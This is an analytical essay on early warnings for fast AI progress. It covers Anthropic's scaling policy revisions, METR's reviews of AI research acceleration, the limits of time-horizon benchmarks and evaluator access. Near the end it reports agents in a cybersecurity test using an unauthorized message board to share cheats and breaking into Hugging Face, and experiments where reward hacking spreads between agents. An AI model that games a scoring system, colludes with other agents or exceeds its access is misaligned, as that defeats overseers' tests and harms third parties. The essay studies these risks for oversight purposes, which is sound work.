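Suppose a company worries that a future model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Its staff first define that ability precisely enough to tell whether a model has it. They cannot safely test the whole task, so they choose partial tests that a model should pass earlier, such as solving laboratory problems that stump beginners. They add a safety margin so that they can act while models are still some way short of the dangerous level. They repeat the tests at set intervals and decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, such as with tighter security, filters on dangerous questions or a halt. Anthropic published an early policy of this type in September 2023, and Holden Karnofsky's 2024 work on "tripwires" for the Carnegie Endowment set out the general idea.

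Anthropic originally aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that margin lasts about ten months, or about five if progress doubles in speed.

The company had trouble complying with even this first version. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, some testers did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one field were not designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

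### Three frameworks compared

The companies set very different triggers for automated AI research. Anthropic's column below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 version | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for AI research | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress runs substantially faster than in the past, or models could replace any Google team that improves AI algorithms |
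| Planned response | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports | Safeguards before release at "High", and also during development at "Critical" | Tighter security and a review of the case for safety |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

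A company whose progress doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's "Critical" level. A company that has crossed its own threshold therefore isn't necessarily ahead of a rival that hasn't. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both AI research levels as not reached.

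In all three companies, people inside the company make the decision. Anthropic has one extra check. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report if the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The October 2024 version dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold margin, and instead required staff to make a case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six and added the first threshold for AI research. The company argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise needless alarms, and that frequent testing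 left too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research.

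This is a reasonable argument about competition, but it removes much of the commitment to act that makes a tripwire useful. Donors waited for a famine declaration in Somalia because they had no obligation to act on the forecasts. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the AI research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors who can all make such an argument. Several companies are releasing similar models within months of one another, so neither condition is likely to hold soon.

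Some changes made the rules stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The other companies have also changed which dangers they track. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed the separate threshold for persuasion, while Google DeepMind's added one for harmful manipulation.

Anthropic described its threshold for AI research as an attempt to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, and admitted that this had been difficult to define. The February 2026 version referred to fitting two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean either that the pace of AI progress had doubled or that researchers' productivity had. In April the company explained that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but overall progress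 was steady or slowing, because other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution.

The July revision took effect a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report. There is no sign that the revision changed the outcome, since evaluators later found that progress had sped up. Still, a company's judgment about whether it has crossed a threshold is harder to trust when the company rewrote that threshold shortly beforehand.

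### The February report's staff survey

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. In a risk report later that month, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how staff used the model.

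METR reviewed the report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR added that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

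People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field since its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the report as it stood on April 27, and its conclusions did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview. By the time outsiders had checked the February report, Anthropic already had this more capable model, which the report did not cover.

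### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, tests of individual tasks could no longer settle the question. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models did so well that higher scores were no longer informative. In the risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic still rated the danger from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems.

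The public report acknowledged that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

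The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have taken it as a fairly clear "no" even though the company's own evidence could barely distinguish "no" from "yes". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's overall finding that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

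### METR's estimate

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR access to internal measurements of its training runs, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It published two reports on November 5.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. A combined index can track progress for longer than any one benchmark, because harder tests remain informative after models master the easy ones. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

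| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index after October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| Range allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR team's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Share of the increase due to AI by October 2026 | About 80%, a subjective estimate |

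The choice of assumptions matters at least as much as the uncertainty in the scores. If the pace were only 1.1 times the old rate, hardly anything would have changed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That figure led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

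The finding depends heavily on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models made a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Forecasters faced a similar choice at the end of 2024, when they had to decide whether o3 was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

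METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the speedup. Anthropic's employees offered several other explanations and disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI could program an experiment that used to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

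The 1.9 figure may also overstate overall progress, for two reasons. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. And the index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so it may miss slower progress on open-ended work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and agents than Epoch's own version, which would make it a better guide to AI research but a worse one to AI in general.

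### The threshold in July and November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. The review also concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should give warning before the risk is high.

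The disagreement over July was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than the reviewers and argued that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

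Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn, mostly in its share sale prospectus. The entries below come from Brinsa, Zinner and Anthropic's policy log.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Policy log | Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force |
| August 14 | Public risk report | AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterward |
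| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened once, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two entries are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about how fast models improve. If METR is right that the threshold could have been met by July 15, the announcement may have come almost four months late.

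Anthropic's policy counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company expects, as well as one it observes. This avoids waiting for test scores to prove the doubling, by which time AI would already have sped up the work that produced them. But outsiders cannot check the expectation, because the filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Panels and companies have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so an alarm based on a forecast could be false.

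Anthropic made these admissions in a prospectus, not on the policy page where it normally records such decisions. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gives them a strong reason to disclose bad news there. But investors may see faster AI progress as good news, so it is hard to guess which way the share sale would have biased the decision.

### Twice as fast at what?

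Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. To double that pace, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before.

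Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so working three times as fast would not triple the rate at which they improve algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of computers, researchers must work about nine times as fast to improve algorithms three times as fast, because the rate of improvement grows with the square root of their speed.

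| Speedup of researchers' work | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Under these assumptions, a company that doubled its researchers' output would raise its overall pace of progress by only about a fifth. Anthropic's wording before its April clarification could therefore mean two very different thresholds, one of which the company might have met much earlier than the other. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the staff's output by the second quarter of 2026, although some colleagues disagreed.

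In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This roughly matches the speedup Cotra's model would require, which Cotra thinks has risen to about 10 times as the easiest improvements are used up. The agreement is weak support because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and small changes in the assumptions of Cotra's model would change its result severalfold.

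Disputes about the unit matter because the unit determines when the warning is triggered. In the same month, a company could find that AI has made its staff 12 times faster, that they write eight times as much code, and that AI progress is 1.9 times as fast. Readers who see either of the first two figures may think the threshold of two was passed long ago, while those who see only the third may think it has not been passed.

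### What the alarm set off

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training models when it meets this threshold. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats or suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and regular tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and it will report its progress to outside reviewers. Anthropic began some of this work before it met the threshold. In November the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

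Preparing early is sensible, but a response that starts automatically is much stronger than one a company is still working out after the alarm. In the Michigan lake, researchers stopped adding nutrients as soon as the indicators crossed preset limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due two months after the company declared the threshold met.

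The executives who decide whether the company has crossed the threshold are the same ones who would have to slow it down. That does not mean they decided dishonestly. Anthropic gave METR access, allowed it to publish an unflattering comparison of the public and private reports, and then declared the threshold met without being forced to. But when the evidence fits any value from 1.1 to 2.9, honest people can choose the answer that least disrupts their plans.

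### Conclusions without the evidence

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back, but readers cannot see its full analysis, which is central to judging whether the speedup will continue.

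Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show other developers how to go faster. The second argument deserves some weight, because if the danger is that AI progress will become too fast to control, a warning that explains how to speed it up could add to the danger.

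Some people could see the evidence without it being published. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A second team of evaluators could also examine the same data and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Otherwise, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, a situation METR itself considers less than ideal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

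On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Earlier reviews had been more limited. The table draws on Brinsa, a September summary by METR (2026), and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

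| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, published September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, the model itself for ten working days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of risks from misaligned models, published October 20 | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither |
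| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Decline requests for data and redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded staff, announced October 15 | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

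Better access improves the evidence. Without it, the public would still have only the August statement that the speedup was below two. Access can also change evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who work inside a company all year can notice changes between risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

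It is less certain that the redactions will be narrow. METR did much of its acceleration assessment before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the heavy redactions may not be typical of what follows. But Anthropic will still have commercial reasons to withhold evidence, and the most informative facts about AI research will often be the most valuable to competitors. Requests to delay publication could also use up the lead time that early access provides.

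METR does not accept payment from the companies, though they give it free access to their models, and it has published findings they would rather have avoided. It still needs their permission to do this work. Because it is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, any flaw in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. OpenAI's use of four evaluators reduces that risk only if some of them examine the same questions.

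The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out their main source of power, which is that they work for regulators that can order a bank to hold more capital or stop a risky activity. Embedded evaluators can only report what they find. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit was in a similar position, able to see the evidence and get a hearing from senior officers but not to order them to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Until Congress passes something similar, an evaluator who finds that a company has crossed a threshold must persuade that company to respond.

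## How current AI indicators would fare against a sudden shift

Besides using what a company discloses, outsiders can test released models, combine the scores into an index, and track incidents in which AI agents broke rules. These methods can detect faster progress on tasks that researchers already test, though often late. They are much weaker when the change begins in an unreleased model, among thousands of interacting agents, or in a company's secret research.

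### What the public indicators measure

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR first pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which, based on this curve, the agent should succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

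A two-hour horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

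The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Two units more ability raises that to 88%, but another two units raise it only to 98%. Easy questions therefore reveal little about strong models, and an index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

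Incident reports cover what agents do outside a test's intended limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR documented dozens of cases of misbehavior across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. A rise in reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running and how closely anyone was watching them, since incidents could double simply because the number of agents doubled.

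### METR's tasks became too easy

In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. By February, METR was describing the suite as "nearly saturated". On May 8, it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The 80% horizon stays usable for longer because it involves much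 shorter tasks. For the Mythos preview it was 3.1 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to create. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more and takes about a month of full-time work. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for that long.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too. Separately, METR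 reported in March 2026 that correcting one mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR published a harder set of tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

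The update also included work that requires judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Other tests of real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons estimated from Epoch's index at 80% success were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

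Both kinds of measurement can be right, because METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring while office work often has neither. But a government that took a 40-hour horizon as proof that AI could replace a researcher for a week would probably be responding to a false alarm.

### How long it took to confirm the last speedup

On April 16, 2026, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a test of whether AI progress had sped up. It uses four measures: Epoch AI's main index, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

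The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. A complicated curve that only matched the past would do badly on this test. They also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best.

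Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. Also, only about a year of its results predate reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

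The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because they measure many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Several accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the best-performing curve, so the test could show that the pace had changed but not how fast progress would be afterward.

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released it that December, so Epoch's test came 16 to 19 months after the change. METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, it grows about 13-fold in 16 months. METR had already mentioned a possible speedup in March 2025, but only six data points supported it.

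Part of the apparent speedup in the time horizon may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of about 40 minutes, so models crossed most of the easy stretch just as progress seemed to speed up. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch's other two measures also accelerated.

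### Growth between two tests

Even a perfect test only describes a model on the day of the test. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

The last column below adds three months for a company to put safeguards in place after a six-month gap between tests.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 9 months |
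|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 4.3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 2 months | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 23-fold |

Suppose a company believes that models become dangerous when their horizon reaches 40 hours. It tests every six months and needs three months to respond. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level and the company doesn't test again for six months. The alarm level must therefore be low enough that the horizon takes at least nine months to grow from there to 40 hours. That level is 9.4 hours if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, but only 1.8 hours if it doubles every two months.

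The company has to choose this margin before it knows whether the pace will change. If it sets the alarm at 9.4 hours and the doubling time then falls to two months, growth uses up the margin in 4.2 months. A model could pass both the alarm level and the danger level between two scheduled tests.

Testing more often helps a lot. With monthly tests, the alarm level could be 10 hours even at the faster pace. But METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result. Frequent testing also cannot shorten the three months needed to respond, and the horizon would still grow almost threefold in that time.

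The margin must also cover measurement error. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Allowing for an error that large lowers the alarm level from 9.4 hours to 1.7, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025. Models reached about 40 hours roughly eight months later if one accepts Todd's estimate for Mythos, or 13 months later if one waits for GPT-6 Astra. An alarm at 1.7 hours would therefore have given about the intended warning, but the company would have had to pay for strong safeguards when its models could do only about two hours of work.

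### If a familiar measure starts rising faster

The public indicators are best at detecting a change in pace on tasks like those they already contain. If the doubling time fell from 4.3 months to two, the horizon after *m* months would be 2^(*m*/2 − *m*/4.3) times what the old trend predicts. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 was less than half its central estimate, so with similar error a new result would have to be about 2.3 times the old trend to stand out clearly. That would take about 4.4 months, by which time the horizon would have grown 4.6-fold. Outsiders would also have to wait for a company to release a model and for METR to test it.

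That estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone knows the old trend exactly and accepts one unusual result as proof. Claude Mythos Preview shows why they might not. It seemed to make six months of progress in about two when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but it was roughly on trend when compared with the best models from all companies. As a reader of Todd's article pointed out, both comparisons used Anthropic's scores. Anthropic had been behind, so Mythos may have been catching up. It may also have used an unusually large increase in computing power that the company could not keep repeating.

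People who follow the measurements closely can still react quickly. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra already considered that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

No government or company has to do anything when METR's chart or Epoch's index rises faster. Anthropic's AI research threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress, but Anthropic decides whether it has happened.

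### If the new ability is in an unreleased model

The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows how little time there may be between a new ability and its use. The question was whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
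| August 28 | OpenAI has begun training a new internal model |
| September 1 | Staff hear rumors that others have solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set agents to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | The agents find a proof, about 88 hours after starting |
| September 6 | GPT-6 Astra finishes a version that a computer can check |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes the proof |

The public learned of the result 11 days after training began. If OpenAI had given METR the model on the first day, a one- to two-week evaluation would have ended between September 4 and 11, around the time of the proof or after it. METR's chart covers only public models, so it would not have changed anyway.

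A standard evaluation might also have missed the ability. METR limits how long each agent works and how much text it can produce. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on this problem, and they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for the whole project would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. OpenAI put the actual cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An outside tester with a normal budget cannot check what a model could do with that many resources.

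Some signs appeared beforehand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a run of AI-assisted proofs that summer. By August 22 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had used AI models to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both efforts drew heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. An expert who knew all this might have expected a breakthrough soon, but most of the public did not know about the Euler proof.

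A proof about fluids is harmless, and the companies' safety frameworks do not set thresholds for mathematics. If the new ability had been in hacking or biology, it could have crossed a threshold just as quickly. OpenAI's "High" level requires safeguards only before release, so it would not stop staff from using the model internally.

### If agents start copying one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13 to share ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

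One agent set up a new board on July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 others had posted on it. A company that reviewed its agents' activity once a week could have missed everything from the first message to the break-in. But OpenAI had a longer warning available, because agents had been using unauthorized boards in training since May (Greenblatt, 2026). If staff had recognized the danger then, they would have had about two months to act.

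Outsiders had no such warning. OpenAI disclosed the break-in after it happened, and the investigators published their report on August 26. Almost all their data came from the week of July 7–13, although the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued afterward. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat, so the public cannot tell from the report how likely another incident is.

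Experiments suggest that testing agents one at a time may miss cheating that spreads between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat.

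An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating solutions, but 34% of the agents who saw those solutions still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A rare behavior becomes likely somewhere in a large group. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 256 does so is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92%.

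If agents copy the first one to cheat, a low rate of cheating among agents acting alone is weak evidence of how a group will behave. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

But agents do not always copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although an earlier study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the 94% figure is not a forecast for agents in general.

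The experiments also suggest a better indicator. Testers could put one cheating agent in a group, count how many others follow, and then see whether warnings work as a response. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent posted a warning, the number fell to 12, and after a second warning it fell to two. But warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. A company would therefore need to respond early, and it could not tell when to do so from company thresholds based on one model's abilities.

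### If only the company knows

A company may know that its research has sped up long before outsiders can confirm it, as may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. Even if Anthropic had published the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, outsiders might not have been able to confirm the speedup, because METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can look for indirect signs. In spring 2026 Todd proposed watching revenue and the price of computing power as well as test scores. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Both changes could mean that AI labor was becoming much more valuable, or that more customers were buying coding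 tools. A company that used its best model only for its own research might show no unusual revenue.

Researchers can also measure how much released models help people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

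Random assignment avoids relying on staff to guess how much AI helps them. But this experiment covered only one task and two released models, and the results appeared more than five months after Fable 5's release. Repeating the experiment inside a company with each new internal model would give much earlier warning if the company let an evaluator publish the results.

### Who would see each shift

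| Shift | What would move first | How early | Who would see it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
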